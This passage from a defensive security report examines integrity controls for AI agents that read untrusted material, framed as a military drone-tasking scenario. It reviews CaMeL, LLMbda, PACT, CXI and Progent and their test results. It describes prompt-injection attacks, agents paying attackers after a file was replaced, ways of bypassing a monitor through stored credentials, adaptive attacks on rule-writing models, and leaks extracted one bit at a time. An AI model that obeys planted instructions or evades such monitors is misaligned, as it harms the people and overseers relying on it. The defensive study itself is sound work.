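Information can also get past the tracking itself. Garby and colleagues found several leaks in CaMeL's interpreter and the software around it, including one that CaMeL's developers had already acknowledged. CaMeL has no general formal proof that its tracking catches everything, and its developers call producing one a crucial direction for further work.

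### What can be proved about control flow

Suppose the officer types a grid square himself and orders a flight there only if the phone contains a reference to a garage. The location is at level 3, but the phone's contents determine whether the drone takes off. Computer scientists call this influence through control flow, and checking only the location's label would miss it.

FIDES's formal guarantee concerns secrets. It covers data passed directly to a tool, but not what an enemy could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive to be practical.

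Garby and colleagues prove the stronger kind for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. In LLMbda, both a program's data and its current position in the code have labels. When the program branches on an answer from the phone, everything it does inside that branch counts as untrusted, so the call to the drone would be at level 0 even if it used the officer's own grid square. CaMeL's interpreter also catches simple cases of this, but LLMbda's proof covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

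The theorem compares two runs that have the same order and the same database but different phones. A language model's output varies, so each phone produces a range of trusted results with different probabilities. Let μ(r) be the probability of trusted result r with the first phone, and ν(r) its probability with the second. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or a label check stops them. The missing probability is

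div(μ) = 1 − Σ μ(r).

The theorem states that some third distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, satisfies μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every r. It follows that

½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If the program always finishes with both phones, the right-hand side is 0 and the phones have no effect on the trusted results. If it fails to finish 10% of the time with one phone and 30% with the other, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.2. The enemy's influence on trusted results is therefore limited by how often the program fails to finish. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer. It does not assume that the model behaves well, but it does depend on developers labeling the sources correctly and putting the right checks on the tools.

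This is close to Biba's theorem for the strict policy, and it likewise rules out a flight to the workshop.

LLMbda therefore includes an endorsement command, which deliberately raises a value's integrity level. Using it gives up the integrity guarantee, although a second theorem shows that it can't be used to leak secrets. The planning model writes any endorsements into its program before the program reads untrusted data, so a planted instruction can't add one.

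Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, and ran it on the same banking tasks. A program often fails on its first run, and the error message may contain untrusted text that the planning model shouldn't see. Randori therefore tests its program on made-up data until it works, and only then runs it on the real files. An army could likewise test a program on a dummy phone before running it on a captured one.

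With Qwen3.7-plus as its model, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs when it could endorse values and 30 when it couldn't. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. Across three models, attacks on the version with endorsement succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request, so the agent followed the user's instruction and paid the attacker.

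## Deciding which actions a lowered agent may take

A model's request for a drone flight has no effect until ordinary software passes it on. That software is the army's last chance to stop a request caused by an enemy's text. It can be fairly simple because it doesn't have to interpret the text.

### The check at the tool call

Before it runs a tool, the software compares the agent's current level, computed from everything in the context, with the level r that the army requires for that tool:

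allow the call if il(agent) ≥ r(tool), and otherwise refuse it.

The software therefore refuses when the lowered workshop agent requests a drone. It doesn't search the courier's messages for planted instructions or ask the model for its reasons, so an enemy can't influence this decision with clever wording. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version in which the software can also ask a person to review the call. Its rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could ask it to do.

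Security engineers call a program that makes all such decisions a reference monitor. James Anderson introduced the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, the system must invoke the monitor every time, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

The first condition fails if the agent has another route to the drone. Suppose the agent can run commands on an army server, and a file there contains the drone system's password. The agent can then log in and task the drone without calling the drone tool. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists such bypasses for seven kinds of tool and claims no protection for actions that bypass the monitor. Such gaps are common in early products. For example, Microsoft's experimental label checks for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent don't yet cover all of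 the agent's tools.

To meet the second condition, the army has to keep the table of required levels where a lowered agent can't edit it. Biba's writing rule prevents such edits if the table is at level 3.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the few lines of code that compare two numbers rely on the software that assigns the labels, connects the tools and runs the computer. According to *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security textbook, engineers often struggle to make the trusted part of a system much smaller than the operating system's core. The rules also need checking. Santos-Grueiro's rules cover 24 tools with 149 fields in total, and the first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious.

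### The workshop's action table

The army can now list what each action changes and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | Level required | Verdict at level 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search public channels | Nothing in the army's systems, but the site receives the query | No | 0 | Allowed |
| Write a case note | One file, labelled level 0 | Yes, until someone relies on it | 0 | Allowed |
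| Write to the shared intelligence database | What other analysts and agents take as vetted | Partly: staff can correct the entry, but not decisions already based on it | 2 | Refused |
| Task a reconnaissance drone | Where the drone flies and what it films | Partly: the operator can recall it, but people below may have seen it | 2 | Refused |
| Nominate a target | The list of places that officers consider attacking | Only before the attack | 3 | Refused |
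| Run code on an enemy network | The enemy's machines, and perhaps others connected to them | Often not | 3 | Refused |

Even an agent at level 3 has trouble running code on an enemy network. The monitor allows its first command, but the reply comes from a machine that the enemy controls. Reading the reply lowers the agent to 0, so the monitor refuses the second command. The agent therefore cannot react to what it finds, and the levels permit only an operation that someone has written out in full beforehand. The officer's order would also have to contain the network's address, because looking it up in the vetted database would lower the agent to 2.

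### Allowed actions that still do harm

A search changes nothing in the army's systems, but whoever runs the site sees the query. If the agent types the courier's number into the search box of an enemy forum, the forum's owner learns that someone is investigating the courier. An enemy could also provoke this kind of leak by putting a different web address on each of his phones. If the agent opened one of those addresses, the enemy would learn which phone the army was reading.

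Integrity levels don't prevent this, because searching requires only level 0. The army needs its secrecy labels instead. Microsoft suggests that software allow a call to a tool that reads from the outside world only if every value in the call is public. Under that rule the agent couldn't search public channels for the courier's number, which is much of what the officer asked it to do. The army could instead download the channels in bulk and let the agent search the downloaded copy, where no outsider sees the queries.

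Several searches can also reveal something that no single one does. The operator of a map site learns little from one search for a garage, but can learn where the army is looking from forty searches for garages in the same few streets. A monitor that judges each call separately allows all forty. To stop them, it would have to count the searches, and someone would have to set the limit.

Even a correctly labelled case note can do harm later, because it lowers any trusted agent that reads it. An enemy whose text ends up in many notes could therefore disable any trusted agent that searches them, without controlling the agent. The army can avoid this by having trusted agents search only notes at their own level or above, and leaving the rest to lowered agents and human analysts.

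### What Windows enforces

Windows has had integrity levels since Vista, and its designers gave up part of Biba's protection to keep ordinary programs working. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* describes four levels: low, medium, high and system. An ordinary user's programs run at medium, and programs with administrator rights run at high. By default, Windows creates every file and other object with a no-write-up rule, so a program at a lower level can't change it. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* adds that no setting turns the checks off, and that by default nobody has the privilege to label an object above their own level.

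Windows also has a no-read-up rule. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that it stops less trusted programs from reading more trusted programs' memory, which may contain passwords. This rule protects secrets, whereas Biba's stops programs from reading data less trusted than themselves. The settings in Microsoft's programmers' reference *SYSTEM_MANDATORY_LABEL_ACE structure (winnt.h)* restrict only programs at a lower level than the object, so they don't stop a trusted program from reading an untrusted file. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* confirms this and says that the program keeps its level afterwards. In these respects Windows follows Biba's ring policy.

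Microsoft decided against a low-water mark because a program may already have trusted files open when it reads an untrusted one. Windows would have to close those files suddenly, which could disrupt the program. If Windows left them open, other low-level programs might reach them by manipulating the lowered program. An agent that logs in to the drone system before it opens the phone creates the same problem, so the army's monitor has to check every call, not only the login.

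The ring policy is much safer if programs that read untrusted data start at a low level. Microsoft ran Internet Explorer at the low level because it assumed that a malicious web page could take over the browser. It gave a few jobs, such as saving a file, to a second program at the medium level. Microsoft says the design assumes that any program that handles untrusted data either runs at a lower level or verifies the data first, but Windows doesn't enforce this.

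An army could copy the browser's arrangement for its agent, but it couldn't rely on Windows to label the phone's contents, because a new file normally gets the level of the program that created it. If extraction software running at medium copies the courier's messages onto an army computer, Windows gives the copy the same level as a letter the user typed.

### Checking each value in a call

Checking a single integrity level for the whole call stops some flights the army would want. Suppose the drone tool takes a location and a note for the operator. In call A, the officer supplies the grid square, and the agent copies a description of the garage's blue door from the phone into the note. In call B, the grid square and the description both come from the phone.

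| Call | Location | Note | Lowest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | From the officer, level 3 | From the phone, level 0 | 0 |
| B | From the phone, level 0 | From the phone, level 0 | 0 |

A monitor that checks only the lowest level must treat A and B alike. If it requires level 2, it refuses both, and if it requires level 0, it allows both. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, in some settings, any monitor that makes one decision about a whole call must either block a harmless call or allow a harmful one.

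Their system, PACT, gives every value in a call one of six roles. A target is a destination such as an email recipient, and a command is something the tool will execute. Credentials are passwords and other secrets, and content is text that the tool merely carries. The other two roles cover values that select an object or change how the tool behaves. Each role has its own required level, so for values v₁ to vₙ the rule becomes:

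allow the call if il(vᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for every i.

The drone's location is a target and might require level 2, while the note is content and requires level 0. Call A passes because its location has level 3 and its note has level 0. Call B fails because its location is below level 2.

PACT traces each value to its source by matching it against earlier text, applying fixed rules, and asking a language model about unclear cases. It keeps the record across several tool calls, so copying a grid square through a file doesn't raise its integrity level. When Fan and colleagues switched off this part in a controlled test, PACT stopped 80% of attacks, down from 100%.

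When given the correct roles and sources, PACT decided all 17 of the paper's test scenarios correctly. On AgentDojo, it had to infer the roles and sources itself. The table converts the paper's security percentages into counts of AgentDojo's 27 attack goals.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attacks stopped, no defence | Attacks stopped, PACT |
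| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 25 | 26 or 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 24 | 26 or 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 | 27 |

The paper's text and table disagree about the first two models, which is why there are two figures. Even without a defence, the models resisted at least 24 of the 27 attacks, so PACT's security gain comes from at most three attacks. Its lead over CaMeL in completed tasks is more convincing. Fan and colleagues describe CaMeL and FIDES as judging whole calls, which is not quite fair, because CaMeL tracks individual values and FIDES can label a call and its location separately.

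PACT's weak point is the information it works from. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. Wrong roles mostly blocked harmless calls. A wrong source can be worse, because it could give an enemy's grid square the officer's integrity level.

PACT also doesn't check why the agent is making the call. Suppose the officer's order mentions the grid square of his own outpost, and a message on the phone persuades the agent to send the drone there. The location comes from the officer, so PACT allows the flight. Fan and colleagues say PACT doesn't cover such attacks, which use a dangerous tool with only trusted values.

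### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), covers the choice of tool and the timing of the call as well. His example is a coding agent that reads an error log. The log may identify the file that failed, but it may not choose which tool runs, mark a change as approved or trigger a second write. CXI handles a call as follows:

1. The software writes the proposed call in a standard form and records it together with the current state of the system.
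2. It checks that each protected field comes from a trusted source or from a typed release, which is a single checked value that counts for that field only.
3. If the tool will execute or interpret a value, such as a database command, the software works out the exact effect and checks that this effect is authorised.
4. It checks for permission to make the call at all, and uses that permission up so that it can't serve for a second call.
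5. It runs the tool. If anything in the call has changed since the checks, the call fails.

CXI treats anything that influenced a choice as a source, even if the words came from elsewhere. If a courier's message led the agent to pick the drone tool, CXI counts the choice as the courier's, even though the tool's name comes from the army's own list. Software can't detect this influence inside a model, but it can have the model write each protected field from a separate prompt that leaves out the phone's text. The army can record evidence that the separate prompt was used if it runs the model itself, but if it rents the model from a company, it can control only what it sends.

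Now suppose the officer's order allows one reconnaissance flight at 16:00, over a location found on the phone, provided that the location is inside a marked search area. The courier's message gives a grid square and adds that headquarters has approved an immediate flight at 50 metres. The agent believes all of it and proposes this call:

| Field | Proposed value | Source | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
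| Tool | Reconnaissance drone | Officer's order | Accepted |
| Location | The grid square | Phone | Accepted as a typed release if it is well formed and inside the search area |
| Altitude | 50 metres | Phone | Refused, because standing policy sets the altitude |
| Approval | Approved by headquarters | Phone | Refused, because only the army's approval system can supply this |
| Time | Immediately | Phone | Refused, because the order says 16:00 |
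| Number of flights | One | Officer's order | Accepted once |
| Note for the operator | Blue door, motorcycle outside | Phone | Accepted as quoted text |

One refusal stops the call. The agent can propose it again with the army's altitude, a genuine approval and the officer's time, and the drone then flies at 16:00. An enemy may still have chosen the destination, because a false grid square can pass the check.

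The phone's contents also affect whether the flight happens, because the agent can't make the call without a grid square. CXI protects that decision too, so the army's policy would have to explicitly allow a valid location from the phone to lead to a flight.

The note is safe only while the operator's software merely displays it. Another agent that reads the notes to plan the route has to treat them as untrusted.

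### What CXI's tests establish

Santos-Grueiro ran a coding agent under CXI in 400 episodes on code repositories.

| Outcome | Episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Completed the task safely | 231 |
| Model's output had an unusable format | 73 |
| No authorisation for the effect | 61 |
| Ran with authorisation but failed the task | 35 |

He observed no escapes, meaning actions that reached a tool without authority for their fields, effect or timing. He also observed none among the actions that CXI let through in 720 AgentDojo episodes. Agents completed 199 of those episodes safely, but the episodes cover six test conditions, so that fraction isn't CXI's own completion rate.

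A monitor that follows fixed rules should block everything the rules forbid, so finding zero escapes mainly shows that the program works as written. It is weak evidence that the rules are right, because Santos-Grueiro defines an escape by those same rules. If an army wrongly classed altitude as harmless text, a low flight that the phone had requested wouldn't count as an escape.

The models' choices are a better argument for having a monitor. In one adversarial test, they proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. Stating the policy in the prompt reduced this to 67, which is still far too many to rely on the model alone. CXI let none of these proposals through.

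Santos-Grueiro also compared the full system, CXI, with simpler ones on 20 attack cases. CXI stopped all 20, and an approximation of per-value checking stopped 12. He built the approximation himself and doesn't present it as a test of PACT. His results also depend on policies he wrote and audited, and he says policies written by others would need their own review.

### Progent and an attacker who adapts

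Filters for planted instructions also did well until attackers studied them and adapted, so good results against a fixed list of attacks should carry less weight as evidence. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a re-test of Progent that includes an adapted attack.

Progent checks the tool and the values in each call against rules for the task, but it doesn't record where the values came from. If a rule confined the workshop's drone to the search area, Progent would treat a grid square the same whether it came from the officer or the phone. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading what the tools return. In Biba's terms, a program that has read level-0 text can then change the monitor's policy. The adapted attack targeted this weakness by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

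| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adapted attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant to fool the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey it. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to the attack's wording as to Progent.

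The test was also small. It used one weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules, on eight user tasks in each of three areas. In the office tasks the agent ignored every attack even without Progent, so only the banking and messaging tasks tested the defence. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its authors are from LaunchSafe, which builds agent-security tools around this kind of monitor. They say the result doesn't establish that such monitors withstand adaptive attacks.

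They also did not test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. In the workshop example, that attack could be a single plausible message naming the wrong garage within the search area.

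## Raising the integrity of information taken from the material

The drone tool requires a location at level 2, and the workshop agent's only grid square came from the phone, at level 0. If information could never rise above the level of its source, the army could never send a drone to a location it found on a captured phone. To use the grid square, the army has to endorse it, which means deliberately raising its integrity level.

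Endorsement is a deliberate exception to Biba's rules, and designers of secure computers have long accepted that some program has to break them. In a paper in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), William Shockley of Gemini Computers pointed out that designers can split a policy into fixed rules about information flow and a set of trusted programs that move information "the wrong way". The hard part is limiting the exception, because an army that endorses everything its agent finds has gone back to the ring policy.

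### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Businesses have the same problem as the army. A company has to accept orders from strangers and still keep its accounts correct. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model based on how companies do this.

Their model divides data into constrained items, which the company trusts, and unconstrained items, such as anything a customer types. Only certified programs, which they call transformation procedures, may change constrained items. The summary in Katzke and Ruthberg lists nine rules. These are the ones that matter most for the workshop:

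| Clark and Wilson's rule | What it would mean for the workshop |
| --- | --- |
| Users change trusted data only through certified procedures | The agent can't write a location into a drone order itself, so it has to call a release procedure |
| The system lists which user may run which procedure on which data | The agent may release a grid square for a reconnaissance flight, but not for a target nomination |
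| A procedure turns outside input into valid data or rejects it, whatever the input | The procedure accepts a well-formed grid square inside the search area and nothing else |
| Different people do different parts of a sensitive job | The engineer who certifies the procedure can't order flights |
| The system logs every operation | The log records the message, the grid square and the flight |
| Someone verifies that trusted data match the real world | An analyst compares database entries with recent imagery |

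The second rule limits where the agent can use the grid square, which a level alone can't do. If the procedure simply raised the grid square to level 2, the agent could also write it into the shared intelligence database, which requires the same level. Shockley had the same problem when he tried to express Clark and Wilson's model with clearances alone. He couldn't let a user run one procedure on one file and a second procedure on another file without also letting the user run the first procedure on the second file, so he had to add a separate list of permitted combinations. Santos-Grueiro's typed releases are similarly limited, since each one counts for a single field.

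An engineer can meet the third rule for a few lines of code that check a grid square, but not for a language model. The quarantined reader may therefore propose a grid square, but ordinary code must endorse it.

That code can check only the form of the grid square and whether it lies in the search area. In the workshop case, the army uses the reconnaissance flight to find out whether drones are built there. This is a good argument for endorsing the grid square for the flight and leaving it at level 0 for every other purpose until the reconnaissance drone has returned.

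### Why ranked levels cannot express a trusted filter

Two years before Clark and Wilson, Earl Boebert and R. Y. Kain argued that ranked integrity levels were unsuited to this job. They were designing a secure computer, the Secure Ada Target, and needed it to print a classification at the top and bottom of every page. One program, the labeller, would add the markings, and another would send the marked pages to the printer. Unmarked pages must never reach the printer. Boebert and Kain called such an arrangement an assured pipeline.

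The workshop needs an assured pipeline too, with a checker in place of the labeller. The agent proposes a location, the checker tests it, and the drone tool uses the checked version. Boebert and Kain considered every way to assign levels to the data before and after such a step.

| Level of the checked location, compared with the unchecked one | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The same | The levels can't distinguish the two, so the drone tool may accept an unchecked location, or another program may alter a checked one |
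| Lower | The same faults |
| Higher | Information flows upward, so the pipeline needs special permission to break the rules |

The third arrangement is the natural one, but the permission is dangerous. In the policies examined, a system gives it to a running process rather than to a particular piece of code, so designers have to prove that no hostile program can ever run inside that process. If the workshop agent held the permission, the army would have to prove this about a language model that reads enemy messages.

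Boebert and Kain proposed type enforcement instead. Every piece of data has a type, every program runs in a domain, and a fixed table states which domains may read or write which types. For the workshop, the table could look like this:

| Program | Phone messages | Proposed location | Checked location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Read | Write | No access |
| Checker | No access | Read | Write |
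| Drone tool | No access | No access | Read |

The table contains no ranks, and nobody needs an exemption from it. An officer can see from the last column that only the checker can produce a checked location and that nothing can alter one afterwards. An engineer then has to prove that the computer enforces the table and that the checker works. Boebert and Kain complained that earlier proofs usually covered only the last of these. Such a proof shows that a labeller works whenever a program calls it, but not that every page must pass through it.

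They also showed that such a table can reproduce Biba's strict and ring policies. An army that adopts type enforcement can therefore keep its levels for everything outside the pipeline.

Engineers later used the same idea for guards, which are programs that pass selected data between networks. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) argues that a guard must be exempt from the level rules to move data from a more secret network to a less secret one, so the rules don't constrain the program that most needs it. Levels are meaningless between two coalition partners because neither side is higher. The article recommends SELinux, which adds type enforcement to Linux. Its policy can allow an incoming process to write to a virus scanner but not read from it, and allow the scanner to write to the outgoing process.

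The computers that handle the information also limit how far its integrity can be raised. *Data Integrity Limitations in Hybrid Security Architectures* examines secure networks built mostly from commercial workstations and finds that they can't keep data at a higher integrity level than the commercial parts have. If the army trusts an ordinary workstation only to level 1, a checked location that passes through it can't arrive at level 2.

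### CW-Lite

Clark and Wilson's certification takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish what each procedure does with every input. *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (2006), by Umesh Shankar, Trent Jaeger and Reiner Sailer, proposes a lighter version called CW-Lite. CW-Lite doesn't require a formal proof of what the whole program does, but a trusted program may take low-integrity input only through interfaces that its developer has built to filter that input.

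Suppose the drone's route-planning software has twenty inputs, and only the location comes from captured material. Under CW-Lite, the developer writes a filter for the location, and the system keeps low-integrity data away from the other nineteen inputs. An engineer has one small filter to examine. The assurance is weaker than Clark and Wilson's, because nobody has proved that the filter is right or that the program correctly handles what the filter lets through.

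CW-Lite suits the drone software much better than it suits the agent. An agent has one main input, its context, and the officer wants to put free text into it. No known filter for free text removes every sentence that could mislead a language model while keeping the sentences the officer needs.

### Who decides to endorse

A correct checker can still do harm if the enemy decides when the agent uses it. Information-flow theory therefore also requires that an attacker be unable to influence the decision to endorse. Researchers first developed a similar condition for secrets, under which an attacker must not influence what a program declassifies.

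This program violates the condition (the function names are invented):

```
place = reader("Where is the workshop?", messages, answer=grid_square)
reliable = reader("Is the sender reliable?", messages, answer=yes_no)
if reliable:
    task_drone(location=endorse(place))
```

The program endorses the location only if the sender seems reliable, but the reader judges the sender from messages that the sender wrote. An enemy who plants a false grid square can therefore also control the decision to trust it. He can surround it with three weeks of dull, consistent messages, or simply write that headquarters has confirmed the location.

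The army can repair the program by basing the decision on something the enemy didn't write. For example, the officer could state in his order that the agent may release one location from this phone, for one flight. Alternatively, the program could look up the phone's owner in the vetted database, using a name the officer supplied, and endorse the location only if the database lists him as a courier. Either method stops the enemy from controlling whether the army trusts his phone, though he can still put a false location on it.

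LLMbda helps to meet this condition because the planning model writes the endorsements before the program reads any untrusted data. It also makes the endorsements easy to find. Garby and colleagues criticise FIDES because its exception for small answers, such as yes or no, is less visible. They accept that the exception is defensible, but on a given run a reviewer can't tell whether a value that passed was an intended exception or an attack. With an explicit endorsement command, the reviewer can search the program for every place where an integrity level rises and ask who approved it.

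Tracking who influenced a value also does not ensure that the value is valid. Li, Mao and Zdancewic argue in *Information Integrity Policies* that information-flow guarantees alone provide weaker integrity than is needed in practice. An army needs both the checker's test of the value and the condition on who may invoke the checker.

### How classified networks import untrusted files

Defence and intelligence agencies already have a routine for bringing untrusted files into trusted networks. They use cross-domain systems, which move data between networks that deserve different amounts of trust. An import typically has three stages:

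1. One-way transfer. A data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, carries the file in. Malware that arrives with the file can't send anything out by the same path. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) adds a protocol break, in which the equipment ends the incoming connection and starts a new one on the other side.
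2. Conversion. Software turns a complex file into a simple one, for example a word-processor document into plain text. A simple format has fewer places to hide code.
3. Independent verification. A separate component checks that the simple file really has the structure it should have. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* describes hardware that does this, so an attacker who takes over the conversion software still has to get past the hardware.

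Everfox and Glasswall both sell such equipment, but government guidance recommends much the same steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists data diodes and content filters among the common technologies. *Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, GCSB, treats conversion as safer than sanitising. Sanitising is meant to remove the dangerous parts of a file and keep the rest, so it depends on detecting those parts, whereas conversion keeps only the content that the converter can interpret.

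The verifier can contain mistakes too. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus recommends generating the checking code automatically from a formal model of the format. The model has to cover relationships between values as well as single values. For example, a drone order with a valid start time and a valid end time makes no sense if the end comes first.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards. Its Raise the Bar strategy applies to every cross-domain system that protects classified government information, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) replaced most of its older guidance in May 2026. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating cross-domain security as a single box between two networks. It assumes that attackers can find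 unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones.

That confidence does not extend to whether the material is true. If the army imported the courier's messages this way, the pipeline would probably remove any code that attacks the software displaying them. The sentence that gives the garage's grid square would come out word for word, true or false, because an import system that changed the meaning of documents would be useless. None of the 13 principles of the older British guidance, listed in UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, is about whether a document is true. They include protection against attacks through file content, auditing, authentication and patching.

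A planted instruction also survives conversion to plain text, because the conversion keeps everything a language model needs to follow it. The army should therefore record that an imported file is safe to open but keep it at integrity level 0.

Fixed-format messages are an exception. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists transferring them between government and military systems as a typical use. If a message can contain only a location, a time and a code for the type of object, it cannot hold a sentence, and the enemy can affect only which values appear.

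### How much an attacker can choose

We can measure that remaining freedom. If N different values would pass the check, an attacker who controls the source can choose among N outcomes, which is

b = log₂ N bits.

| What the army lets through | Values that pass | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of five analysts to notify | 5 | 2.3 |
| A one-kilometre square in a search area of 5 by 5 kilometres | 25 | 4.6 |
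| A date within one year | 365 | 8.5 |
| A one-kilometre square in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| A ten-metre square in the same area | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |
| 100 characters of text, using 26 letters and a space | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475.5 |

The officer's search area therefore cuts the enemy's choice from 10,000 squares to 25. The enemy can lure the drone over an air-defence battery only if the battery is in one of those 25. The drawback is that the agent can't send the drone to the real workshop if the workshop is outside the search area.

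Releases add up. If an agent lets through several values, the attacker's total choice is at most

log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ Nₖ bits.

Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 cases, more than enough to pick one of the 10,000 squares. An agent that asks "Is it in the northern half?" and then keeps halving the area will extract a full grid square one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues found the same weakness in how CaMeL protects secrets. A failed policy check can reveal one bit, and because ordinary software outside CaMeL's tracking reruns failed programs, an attacker can repeat this until he has the whole secret. The army would have to limit the total information released during a task as well as the size of each answer.

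The number of bits measures how many options an attacker has, but it is a poor guide to the damage he can do. Suppose the officer already suspects the garage. He types its grid square himself and orders the agent to nominate it as a target if the phone confirms that people build drones there. The reader can answer only yes or no, but a yes is enough for an enemy who wants the army to attack that garage, perhaps because a rival owns it.

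| Action | What the enemy chooses | Bits | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance flight | One of 10,000 squares | 13.3 | The army wastes a flight or loses a drone |
| Target nomination | Whether to nominate the garage | 1 | The army attacks innocent people |

Although a target nomination takes only one bit, it is clearly a worse action to leave to the enemy than a flight. The army should first ask what the most harmful permitted value would do. If it could accept that result, as it probably could with a wasted flight, a small typed release is a reasonable endorsement. For a target nomination, even the smallest possible release is too large, and the army will want a person to decide.

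### Human approval as endorsement

When an officer approves a drone flight to a location from the phone, he endorses the location. RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues, relies on the user in the same way. In their example, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The agent can't do the task unless the recipe, which comes from an untrusted website, influences the purchase, so RTBAS lets the user make the final decision.

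The officer's approval is worth only as much as what he checks, and that depends on his screen.

| What the officer sees | What he can check | What the enemy may have influenced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed flight, with buttons to approve or refuse | Whether a flight there makes sense to him | The location |
| The agent's summary of the evidence as well | Whether the summary supports the flight | The location and the summary |
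| The original message, its sender and the exact tool call | Whether the message supports the flight | The location and the message |

An officer who reads only the agent's summary can check it against what he already knows, so he would refuse a flight over his own outpost or a friendly embassy, but he hasn't checked the evidence. The agent wrote the summary at level 0, after reading the phone, and a planted instruction may have told it to describe the location as confirmed. If the officer knows nothing about the garage beyond the summary, the enemy can influence his decision to endorse, which the condition from information-flow theory forbids.

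Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the stored message and the exact call. The agent's account can appear beside them, marked as level 0. An officer who can't read the courier's language still needs a translation, and if the quarantined reader made it, he is again relying on a model that has read the enemy's text. A human linguist or a separate translation tool that is given only that message would provide a better check, although the message could also be written to mislead the second tool.

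The number of confirmation requests matters too. Zhong and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT, required users to confirm every tool call. Like CaMeL's developers, they worry that constant requests tire users, but they don't measure this.

If an officer needs five minutes to read a message and compare it with the proposed call, he can properly check 96 requests in an eight-hour shift (these numbers are invented). If his agents send him 400, he has 72 seconds for each. He will either skip the messages or leave most of the requests waiting, and leaving them waiting makes him look like the bottleneck.

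A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid more than they should. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid were more likely than those without it to miss events that it failed to point out, and many followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. The students weren't officers and the aid wasn't a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about approving an agent's calls. Still, an officer whose agent has been right 300 times is in a similar position when it first passes on a planted location.

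Integrity labels can reduce the number of requests for confirmation. RTBAS interrupts the user only when its labels can't establish that a call is safe. In a test of accidental privacy leaks, Zhong and colleagues compared it with an ideal judge that always knew which calls needed confirmation. In all but one task, RTBAS and the judge let the same calls run without asking. The test concerned secrecy, so it doesn't show how many requests an army would face over captured material. An agent that works mainly from captured phones will often need to use untrusted values, and each use could produce a request.

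Clark and Wilson's separation of duties is another safeguard for the most serious actions. In their purchasing example, one employee requests the goods, another issues the order, a third confirms delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The army could similarly have one officer order the search and another, who has seen none of the agent's summaries, read the original messages before anyone nominates a target. The second officer is less committed to finding the workshop. This check requires another trained person on every shift, so the army can use it for target nominations but probably not for every drone flight.

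## False information that carries no instructions

An enemy can mislead the workshop agent without telling it to do anything. He sends the courier an ordinary message with the wrong grid square, and the agent finds the location and reports it, exactly as its officer ordered. Defences against prompt injection can't help, because the message contains no instructions to block.

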